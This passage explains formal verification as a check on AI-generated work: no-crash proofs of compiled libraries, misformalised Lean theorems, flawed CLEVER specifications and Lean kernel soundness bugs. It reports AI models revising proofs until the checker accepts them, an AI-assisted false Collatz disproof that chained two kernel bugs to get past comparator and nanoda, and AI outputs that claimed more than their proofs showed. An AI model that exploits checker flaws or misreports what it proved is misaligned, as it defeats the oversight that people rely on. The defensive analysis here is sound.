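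False content can pass too. If a supplier's web page gives the wrong price, the quarantined model may copy it into a summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. CaMeL's tags show that the price came from the web page, but not that it is wrong. A policy could block all text from untrusted sources, but then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of a web page.

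## Proofs that compiled software cannot crash

The gates, interpreters and permission checkers between an agent and its tools are programs too, and they have bugs. The customer-service gates described earlier let a tool call go ahead whenever they crashed. Until recently, proving that a program can't crash took experts so long that few people tried.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the startup Theorem reported doing this for a large amount of ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The guarantee covers 239 test programs and every input under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

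### From a random test to a theorem

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program random or slightly altered data millions of times and checks for crashes. Most libraries can't run on their own, so a programmer writes an entry point, a short piece of code that receives a block of bytes and passes it to the library. For a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, the entry point might parse the bytes, print the result and release the memory.

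An entry point is already most of a specification. Whoever wrote it expects the library to finish normally whatever bytes arrive, and any exception is a bug. A fuzzer tests this expectation on as many inputs as it has time for. Anthropic and Theorem turned it into a claim about all of them:

*For every input shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

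A memory error happens when a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for a piece of data. Attackers can often exploit such errors. An assertion is a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them against the claim.

Nobody could establish this by running the program on every possible input, because the number of inputs has more than 150 million digits. A proof covers all of them at once. Suppose a JSON library copies the text between two quotation marks, one character at a time, into a buffer with 64 places, numbered 0 to 63. Let i be the number of characters copied so far, so the next character goes in place i. Before each copy, the program checks that i < 64 and stops if the check fails.

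At the start, i is 0. The program copies a character only when i is below 64, so the character lands in places 0 to 63, and afterwards i is at most 64. This stays true however many times the program repeats the step, so no text can make it write outside the buffer. The proof that refunds on an order never exceed 500 used the same reasoning.

### What happens when a proof gets stuck

Suppose the programmer had written i ≤ 64 by mistake. The proof now has to show that place i exists whenever i is at most 64, which is false for i = 64. The failed step also shows how to trigger the bug, since a text of 65 characters puts its last character just past the end of the buffer. Claude can then change the check to i < 64 and retry the proof, which now succeeds.

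A fuzzer would probably find that bug too, because it tries many long texts. It would be less likely to find a bug that appears only when a four-byte field holds one particular value, which random guesses would almost never hit. Good fuzzers improve on random guessing by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches, but they can still miss a value that a proof would have to cover.

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on the Russian open-source news site OpenNET, says that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. According to Anthropic, some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

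A proof can also get stuck on a correct program, and it may take a while to tell whether the program has a bug. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, describes spending hours on a proof before realising that the claim was false. One way to check is to build an input from the failed step and run the program on it, since a crash would confirm that the bug is real.

A proof about a patched library doesn't apply to the copy on someone's computer until the library's maintainers accept the patch and the user installs it. The materials Anthropic is publishing include proofs for entry points that needed no changes, and these apply to the original code. They also include specifications for entry points that Claude could not prove, which the figure of 239 excludes.

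### Why the proofs concern machine instructions

A compiler translates the code programmers write into processor instructions. A proof about that code holds for the running program only if the compiler translated it correctly. The original seL4 proof therefore had to assume the compiler was correct. Anthropic and Theorem proved their claims about the compiled instructions, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them.

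Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives another reason to work at this level. The same method covers programs from many compilers and programming languages, including handwritten machine code. In the Anthropic project, each program was a static binary, a single file that contains both the library and the standard functions it relies on, so the proof has to deal with those functions too.

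Proofs about compiled software require a great deal of detail. In C, the line `buffer[i] = c` names the buffer. The compiled version is typically an addition that computes an address and an instruction that stores one byte there. Neither instruction records where the buffer ends, so the proof has to track which addresses belong to the buffer and show that the computed address is one of them. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

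The instructions are for RISC-V, an open processor design. Leip calls x86, the design in most servers and many laptops, notably harder to model mathematically. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, where the compiler produces different instructions, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the software they use. A bug in the C code usually appears in every compiled version, though, so a patch that fixes it on RISC-V generally fixes it on other processors too.

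Proofs for the more common processors are starting to appear. On 30 October, Leip's employer, the security firm Zellic, announced a machine-checked proof covering a whole Linux process that runs an x86 program linked with the standard C library glibc. Zellic believes it is the first such proof to be published. Eleven days later, Google DeepMind published proofs about Signal's encryption software on Arm processors.

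### What software proofs used to cost

The usual comparison is seL4, an operating-system core whose first proof appeared in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is about 435 lines of C per person per year. Langley, drawing on the project's own retrospective, adds that the team spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the system, even though the project was large enough for its engineers to gain experience.

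The Anthropic project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. OpenNET reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times as long as seL4's. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines. Keles doesn't explain the higher figure, which might include drafts that Claude threw away.

These comparisons make the progress look larger than it was. The few weeks measure elapsed time rather than labour, and leave out the cost of running the AI model. The theorems are also much weaker than seL4's, which prove that the system does what a detailed specification requires. The proofs run to 180 million lines partly because nobody tried to keep them short.

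The length of a proof matters less than it seems, because the proof assistant's kernel checks it and nobody has to read it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, whereas a person has to review AI-generated code that comes without a proof.

Langley mentions two ways the content of a proof still matters. Engineers traditionally organise proofs carefully so that a small change to the program doesn't force them to redo everything, and a complicated enough proof can make the checker run out of memory. Because AI labour is cheap, Claude could presumably redo a proof after each change, which reduces the first problem but doesn't solve the memory problem.

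People do have to read the specification and the description of the processor. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind work on Signal, reports about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description. A careful reader would need about 130 hours to read those 26,000 lines at 200 lines an hour. That is practical for software that many people depend on, but not for a plan that an agent wrote a minute ago and will run once.

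### The assumptions behind the 239 proofs

The proofs cover a program running in a formal model of a computer. Each simplification in that model means the proofs do not rule out some kind of failure on a real computer.

| Assumption | A failure the proof does not rule out |
|---|---|
| The program runs on a RISC-V processor that behaves as described | A crash in a version compiled for x86, or one caused by faulty hardware |
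| The program has a single thread, so it does one thing at a time | Two threads change the same data at once and corrupt it |
| The program is one static file | A program that loads the library separately gets a different version |
| The program has a fixed amount of memory | A smaller device runs out of memory partway through |
| Linux responds as the formal model describes | The real system returns an answer that the formal model doesn't include |
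| The input is under 64 MB | A 70 MB file causes a crash |
| The program starts at one of the chosen entry points | A bug in a function that none of those entry points call |

The Rocq kernel must also be correct, and kernels occasionally have bugs. For example, Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted a false proof in July 2026.

The last row of the table is probably the most important for someone who uses one of these libraries in their own application. The proof covers every input but only one way of using the library. Suppose the entry point parses some text, prints the result and then releases the memory. An application might release the memory before printing, which is a classic memory error. The theorem doesn't cover that order of calls, so the application can crash even though every function in it has appeared in a proof.

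Reusing existing tests has an advantage, though. People wrote the entry points to find bugs, before anyone planned to prove anything about them. Claude couldn't choose a specification that was easy to prove, as it might have if it had written both the claim and the proof.

### Programs that run cleanly and return the wrong answer

A program that ignores its input and exits at once satisfies the no-crash claim. The claim has the same weakness as the one satisfied by the deletion plan that deletes nothing. The libraries in OSS-Fuzz do more than exit, but the theorem would hold even if they didn't.

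Wrong answers can matter a lot when software checks an agent's actions. Suppose an agent's request contains the same field twice:

```
{"order": 81, "refund": 500, "refund": 5000}
```

When a key appears twice in a JSON object, some libraries keep the first value and others keep the last. Suppose a plan lists the refund amount as 500 and then as 5,000. If the gate keeps the first value and the payment tool keeps the last, the gate approves a refund of 500 and the tool pays 5,000. Both programs could have a no-crash proof, because neither one crashes or accesses memory it shouldn't.

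Bugs like this are hard to find automatically because a fuzzer can't recognise them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how a program should work. The paper compares four ways of searching for such bugs with AI models and reports that the simplest methods worked best. A proof can use these implicit rules only after someone writes them down.

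The theorem is that no assertion fails, so a programmer can strengthen the theorem by adding an assertion to the entry point, for example that printing a parsed file and parsing it again gives the same result. A proof of the same general form then also covers that property of the output. How much each of the 239 theorems establishes therefore depends partly on which assertions its test already contained.

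Researchers have also directly proved properties stronger than the absence of crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression library, follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its file format. Code that never crashed but wrote unreadable files would not meet that standard.

The Signal proofs go further. They establish, among other things, forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become private again after a theft. A human-guided AI agent wrote the specifications, and other agents worked on the proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026)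 reports that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library. As in the Anthropic project, the choice of entry point limits what the result covers.

### The two bugs in lean-zip

Even a much stronger specification can leave gaps, as the two bugs in the compression library lean-zip show. Its main theorem, which holds at any compression level, is:

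decompress(compress(data)) = data

The equation rules out the most important kind of wrong answer, but it doesn't specify the compressed file's format. "Compress" and "decompress" would satisfy it even if both returned their input unchanged, so a compression library also needs a theorem about the format, like the one for the Linux kernel's zlib.

The equation also applies only to compressed data that lean-zip itself produced. It doesn't establish what happens when the library tries to decompress a file that no compressor would write. An attacker can send such a file, and fuzzers concentrate on them.

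One of the two was a denial-of-service flaw in the code that reads ZIP archives. An attacker could use it to make the program run out of memory and stop working. The theorem covers only what happens once the data is in memory, and the archive reader runs before then. Excluding the flaw would have required stating and proving another theorem, for instance that reading an archive never takes more than a certain amount of memory.

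The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory and files for every compiled Lean program. According to release notes from Lean (2026), the runtime miscalculated how much memory to reserve when reading a file. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, and a sum that goes past this limit starts again from zero. If a program asks to read 2⁶⁴ − 8 bytes and the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, the result is 16. The runtime then reserves 16 bytes and copies the file's contents into them, overwriting whatever memory lies beyond.

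In Lean's logic, a block of bytes is a mathematical list, which has no memory to overwrite. The theorem about compression was true of those lists, but it held for the running program only if the C++ code handled the bytes correctly. The fixed runtime stops with an out-of-memory error instead. This could still count as a failure under a strict no-crash specification, but it is far less dangerous than letting an attacker overwrite memory.

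A no-crash proof of the compiled program would have had different strengths and weaknesses.

| Kind of failure | lean-zip's theorem | A no-crash proof of a compiled entry point |
|---|---|---|
| The restored file differs from the original | Ruled out | Not ruled out, unless the test has an assertion about it |
| A hostile file causes a crash | Not ruled out | Ruled out, if the entry point reads such files |
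| The language's runtime has a memory error | Not ruled out | Ruled out wherever the entry point uses the runtime |

Attempting the second kind of proof would probably have exposed the runtime bug, because the runtime's instructions are in the same file as the rest of the program. It would have exposed the archive bug only if someone had picked the archive reader as an entry point and counted running out of memory as a failure.

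When bumbledraven (2026) posted the experiment to Hacker News as *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, one reader objected that the tester had found no errors in the code that the proofs covered. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but people who install lean-zip also run the unverified archive reader and runtime, and they are likely to think "proved correct" applies to all of it. Keles similarly complains that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified.

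The same pattern appears outside Lean and AI-written proofs. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reviews a decade of verified cryptographic software. Large verified components stayed free of bugs, but bugs appeared repeatedly in the unverified code around them, such as the wrappers that other programs use to call the library. Developers and users often found these bugs through manual review and testing. This is one team's experience with its own projects, but it suggests that testers should spend most of their time on what the proofs don't cover.

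### What a plan checker could gain from such proofs

The most direct use would be to prove things about the checkers. A proof that the customer-service gates can't crash would remove one way for a forbidden refund to get through. Those gates are Python programs, so a proof at the level of machine instructions would also have to cover the interpreter that runs them. Such a proof may become easier. OpenNET reports that Claude has written an interpreter for a subset of Python in Rust and applied Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs, to it.

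Cedar could also benefit from a proof that the compiled Rust version, which companies run, always gives the same answer as the verified Lean version. Only random tests currently check that the two versions agree. A proof that the Rust version cannot crash would not be enough, since it could run without crashing and still permit a request that the Lean version forbids.

Formal verification could also apply to the tools a plan uses. The proof about the plan to clear old customer records assumed that the deletion tool removes exactly the records it receives. Someone could prove this once, and every later proof about a plan that uses the tool could rely on it. A specification takes a lot of work to write, and that work is much more worthwhile for a tool than for a single plan, because the same tool may run thousands of times a day.

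A correct tool will still carry out a bad plan. A proof that Railway's interface never crashes and always does what a request specifies would not have prevented the deletion of the PocketOS database, because the deletion request was valid.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a verification firm, which benefits if that work is hard, but their example is good. The head of Claude Code had an AI model describe part of Anthropic's agent software in formal languages, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but note that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the code is correct.

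## What a computer-checked proof by an AI does and does not show

In mathematics the specification is the statement of a theorem, and AI models now prove theorems faster than people can read the statements. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its AI models. OpenAI said the models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Benjamin Friedman's *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). About 45% of the papers came with code for the proof assistant Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

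A paper that comes with Lean code does not necessarily have a computer-checked proof of its main theorem. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret claims that a proof was checked in Lean, counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and described the files only as code that goes with the papers. The post's author suspects that OpenAI published them before finishing some of the formalisations.

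Paper 194 presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the full conjecture, though the post calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself. Even if Lean's kernel checks every line of that file correctly, a mathematician would still have to read the paper to find out whether the proof of the full conjecture works.

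The post recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by an AI model:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Software can do most of the work of answering the last three questions, but the first needs someone who understands both Lean and the mathematics. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody has yet answered all four questions, although the post's author has no reason to expect failures.

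### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena Project post gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

ℕ is the set of natural numbers, which in Lean includes 0. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, much as a type checker accepts a cutoff date of tomorrow. To fix it, the author has to add the condition that a, b and c are greater than 0.

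Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. A misstatement that is true, and easier to prove than the intended theorem, is more dangerous. Suppose someone added the condition about positive numbers but typed n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3. Fermat proved that case in the seventeenth century. The proof would compile, and the file could still be titled "Fermat's Last Theorem".

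Mistakes are harder to spot in definitions than in the theorem itself. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, define n as the smallest natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If the next line defines r as 1/(n + 1), then n is 0 and r is 1 in Lean, which gives no warning and accepts proofs about r. A reader who looks only at the final theorem sees a correct equation about r, even though r is undefined in the original text.

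Some statements depend on many definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement's file imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those lines define what the theorem means. A careful reader would need about 28 hours to check them at 200 lines an hour. The Xena Project author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

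A completed proof is good evidence against one kind of mistake in the definitions. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But the proof would still succeed if a definition was too loose and also matched groups that don't belong on the list, because the extra matches would make the theorem easier to prove.

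*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measures how often AI models write statements that compile but mean the wrong thing. For an AI agent that could use Lean while it worked, the share of statements that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share that also satisfied two AI judges. People then reviewed all the rejected statements and confirmed that 23.8 of those points were real translation errors. Feedback from Lean helped the agent write more statements that compiled, but nearly half of the extra ones failed the judges' test of meaning. (AI models make similar errors when they translate plans into temporal logic.)

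AI judges can also miss errors on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI models did most of the checks on whether the translations preserved the meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books. Meta had counted 56% of that book's target statements as formalised, but McCarthy could not find one of these without a fatal error.

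### Wrong specifications in the CLEVER benchmark

Programs can have the same problem, since a program can be proved correct under a bad definition of "correct". CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. An AI agent first writes its own specification from the English description and proves it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference.

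In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on the whole CLEVER benchmark and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 problems. The CLEVER team reviewed each finding and accepted all of them. Earlier automatic testing had flagged only 18 problems.

The reference specifications tended to require too little, for example by leaving the output unspecified for some inputs. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it does.

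The wrong references also made the agents look worse than they were. With a simple prompt, the agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote what it judged to be reasonable specifications for 147 problems, and the researchers inspected those judgements. It could prove only 59 of the specifications equivalent to the reference. Some of the mismatches came from ambiguous English, and Sosso and colleagues found 13 further problems whose description had a second defensible reading. In a run with more detailed guidance, Claude did not match the reference on 105 problems. The researchers then asked it to write out every admissible reading of those problems, and only 15 of the 290 candidates it produced were equivalent to the reference.

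Two specifications can also be logically equivalent just because no program can satisfy either one, which makes the equivalence useless.

The proof attempts exposed many of these errors. When an agent could not prove that two specifications were equivalent, it had to explain why, if possible with an example where they disagreed. A company could use the same method for the rules in a gate. Two AI models would translate the written policy separately, and a failed proof of equivalence would give a person a specific case to decide, such as whether a booking made exactly 24 hours ago can still be cancelled. But the proof would still succeed if both models misread the policy in the same way.

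### When Lean checks a different argument

Even if the Lean statement is exactly right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues show this with a small example. The claim is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, although p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which the square can't be negative and x + 1 is not negative either.

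When asked to write the wrong proof in Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only the wrong proof and Lean's acceptance might conclude that the proof was valid. The usual procedure makes this likely, because the model revises its code until Lean accepts it and nothing checks whether the code still resembles the original argument.

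Their main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. Lemma 8.6 in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of a second function. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5 derivatives.

The extra derivative comes from a different way of summing an infinite series. Both versions use m derivatives to match the output and one more to undo a differential operator. The paper then uses three further derivatives to make the terms of the series shrink with the cube of the frequency, while the Lean code uses four to make them shrink with its fourth power. Both series converge, but the Lean theorem is weaker because it requires one more derivative. The Lean proof also uses a substantially different argument, and reaches a different bound, in the step that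 limits the effect of pressure.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the Navier–Stokes theorem to be correct. They argue that the code doesn't verify OpenAI's written proof, but they make no claim about whether that proof is correct.

If the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by blow-up and the kernel has accepted a genuine proof, then solutions can blow up, however bad the paper might be. That is enough for anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't help a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6, because Lean has checked only the weaker version. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) adds that translating a written argument faithfully exposes its gaps, whereas proof automation can fill them without anyone noticing. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority, since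 mathematicians come to understand a claim by trying to refute it themselves.

For a plan, usually only the theorem matters. If an agent proves that its plan deletes no record under a legal hold, the proof holds even if the agent's written explanation of the plan is wrong. But a manager who reads only the explanation before approving the plan may be relying on claims that the proof doesn't cover.

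Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI translator can always tell whether a mathematical text makes sense, even if it could solve the halting problem. They use a harder version of the smallest-number example, with polynomial equations for which no general method can determine whether such a number exists. Like Rice's theorem, this result applies to a translator that must be right about every possible text. A practical translator can decline doubtful passages, and the result doesn't establish how common those are in real papers.

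### Compiling the code and checking its axioms

Answering the second question on the list, whether the code compiles, can require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked the Xena Project author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of the real Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

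The third question matters because an AI model that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it might find a loophole instead of a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It recommends checking these with a program called comparator. A person puts the theorem statement in a trusted file, the AI model's proof goes in a second file, and comparator checks that the second file proves the same statement using only permitted axioms. The example configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits three standard axioms. With that setting, comparator should reject the very short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published, because that proof needed an extra axiom about compiled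 code.

### The Collatz "disproof"

In July 2026 a false proof got past comparator too. It concerned the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found a starting number that doesn't reach 1.

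On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean accepted the disproof, which exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that has no valid proof, and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the timeline in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

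The bug involved nested types, such as a tree in which each node contains a list of smaller trees. To handle a nested type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. If none of the original type's fields used a parameter, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression there was enough to prove False, and therefore the negation of the Collatz conjecture. The part of Lean that reads ordinary proofs would have caught the expression, so the exploit had to pass it directly to the kernel.

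Kumar's disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not have the nested-type bug, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had a different bug. It did not check a type's name in one kind of expression. The disproof contained an expression that the old nanoda accepted, in a place that the official kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

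Lean's kernel had other bugs that summer, and AI models helped find several of them. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one, which Lean's developers fixed on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five confirmed soundness bugs, two of which could get past comparator when it ran without a second checker.

Rocq has had similar trouble. People using Claude found seven bugs in its kernel, the program that checked Anthropic's 239 no-crash proofs. A kernel bug undermines a proof only if the proof relies on it, so rechecking the proofs with a corrected kernel would settle most doubts.

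### Why checkers need different bugs

A false proof gets past two checkers only if it exploits a flaw in each. If both have the same flaw, one exploit is enough. Lean's bugs in 2026 include examples of both.

| Bug in the official kernel | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters in nested types (the Collatz bug) | Only an older version, because of a separate bug |
| A faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | Yes |
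| A cache that wrongly combined earlier results about equality | No |
| A memory counter that could overflow | No, because nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime |

The last three rows come from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). A third checker, lean4lean, probably did not have the second bug, but it did have the first because its code for such types is a port of the official kernel's. Adding lean4lean would therefore not have stopped the Collatz disproof. This is the shared-flaw problem from the arithmetic of stacked checks. But Kumar's disproof also combined two unrelated bugs, so an AI model searching for a way past the checkers can defeat them even when their errors would rarely coincide by chance.

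Lawrence Paulson, a longtime developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed the kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. Paulson's point therefore no longer holds, although someone had gone looking for these bugs. His stronger argument is for a smaller kernel, which has fewer places for such bugs. Isabelle builds nested types out of simpler principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in that work can't produce a false theorem.

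Lean's developers have added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, in Lean and proved, under close human supervision, that it never accepts a contradiction. Any remaining errors are therefore most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime. To guard against those, Joachim Breitner had an AI model translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two checkers share this proven algorithm but use different compilers and runtimes, which have not been proven correct.

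That proof relies on the official kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that standard set theory contains no contradiction. Five kernels would also all be wrong if the rules of Lean's logic were inconsistent, but this is unlikely. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) recounts earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent when it also assumes that infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" exist. These are very large infinite sets that logicians have studied for decades.

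Running extra checkers on a short proof about a plan takes little time. Con-leche can check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But de Moura says the current method of running external kernels does not scale to the largest AI-written projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

Adding more checkers also doesn't help with the first question on the list. In November, Artificial Wasteland, a website written by instances of an AI model, applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and after repairs six kernels accepted all 26. But the site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that AI agents compared the files with the site's descriptions of them and found 13 that claimed more than the files proved.

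## Proofs about neural networks, from aircraft collision avoidance to language models

The proofs described so far are about things outside the AI model, such as a plan it wrote or the software that checks the plan. A proof about the model itself would cover every output it could produce. Researchers have done this for small neural networks, and the best-known example is a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

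### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looks up each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft electronics. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It returns five scores, one for each possible piece of advice. The advice is either "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

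Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. These tests are weaker evidence for a network than for a table, because a network gives an answer for every combination of distances, angles and speeds, and a bad answer could lie between two tested points.

One of the properties that Katz and colleagues tried to prove is that if the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. Since low scores are good, this prevents the network from rating "clear of conflict" very badly when there is no threat. Written as bounds on the inputs and outputs, the property is:

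ρ ≥ R, v_own ≥ V and v_int ≤ W ⟹ y_clear ≤ c

Here ρ is the distance, v_own and v_int are the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder, y_clear is the score, and R, V, W and c are fixed numbers. The two angles can take any value. As with the refund rule in Cedar, a solver searches for a violation, which here is an input within the bounds for which y_clear is above c.

### A network small enough to check by hand

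A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. The ACAS Xu networks use ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each network contains 300 ReLUs.

A network with only two shows the difficulty. Let a and b be any numbers between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b).

Suppose someone wants to prove that y is never negative. Interval arithmetic works out the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity in turn.

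| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0 | 2 |
| a − b | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b) | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(a − b) | 0 | 1 |
| y | −1 | 2 |

The computed lower bound for y is −1, so the calculation doesn't prove the property. But y could equal −1 only if a + b were 0 and a − b were 1, which is impossible because the first requires a to be 0 and the second requires a to be 1. Interval arithmetic keeps separate ranges for a + b and a − b and doesn't track that both depend on the same a and b.

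Better methods keep some of that information. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) covers zonotopes, for example, which are shapes that record how several quantities depend on shared inputs. Another method bounds each ReLU with straight lines. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Putting a − b in place of z gives

y ≥ (a + b) − (a − b + 1)/2 = (a + 3b − 1)/2.

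The right-hand side is lowest when a and b are both 0, where it equals −1/2. This is closer to the truth than −1, but it still doesn't prove the property.

Splitting on the sign of a − b proves that y ≥ 0. ReLU(a + b) needs no split because a + b is never negative. If a is at least b, then ReLU(a − b) is a − b, and y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. If a is less than b, then ReLU(a − b) is 0, and y = a + b. Neither 2b nor a + b can be negative, so y ≥ 0 in both cases.

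### How the number of cases grows

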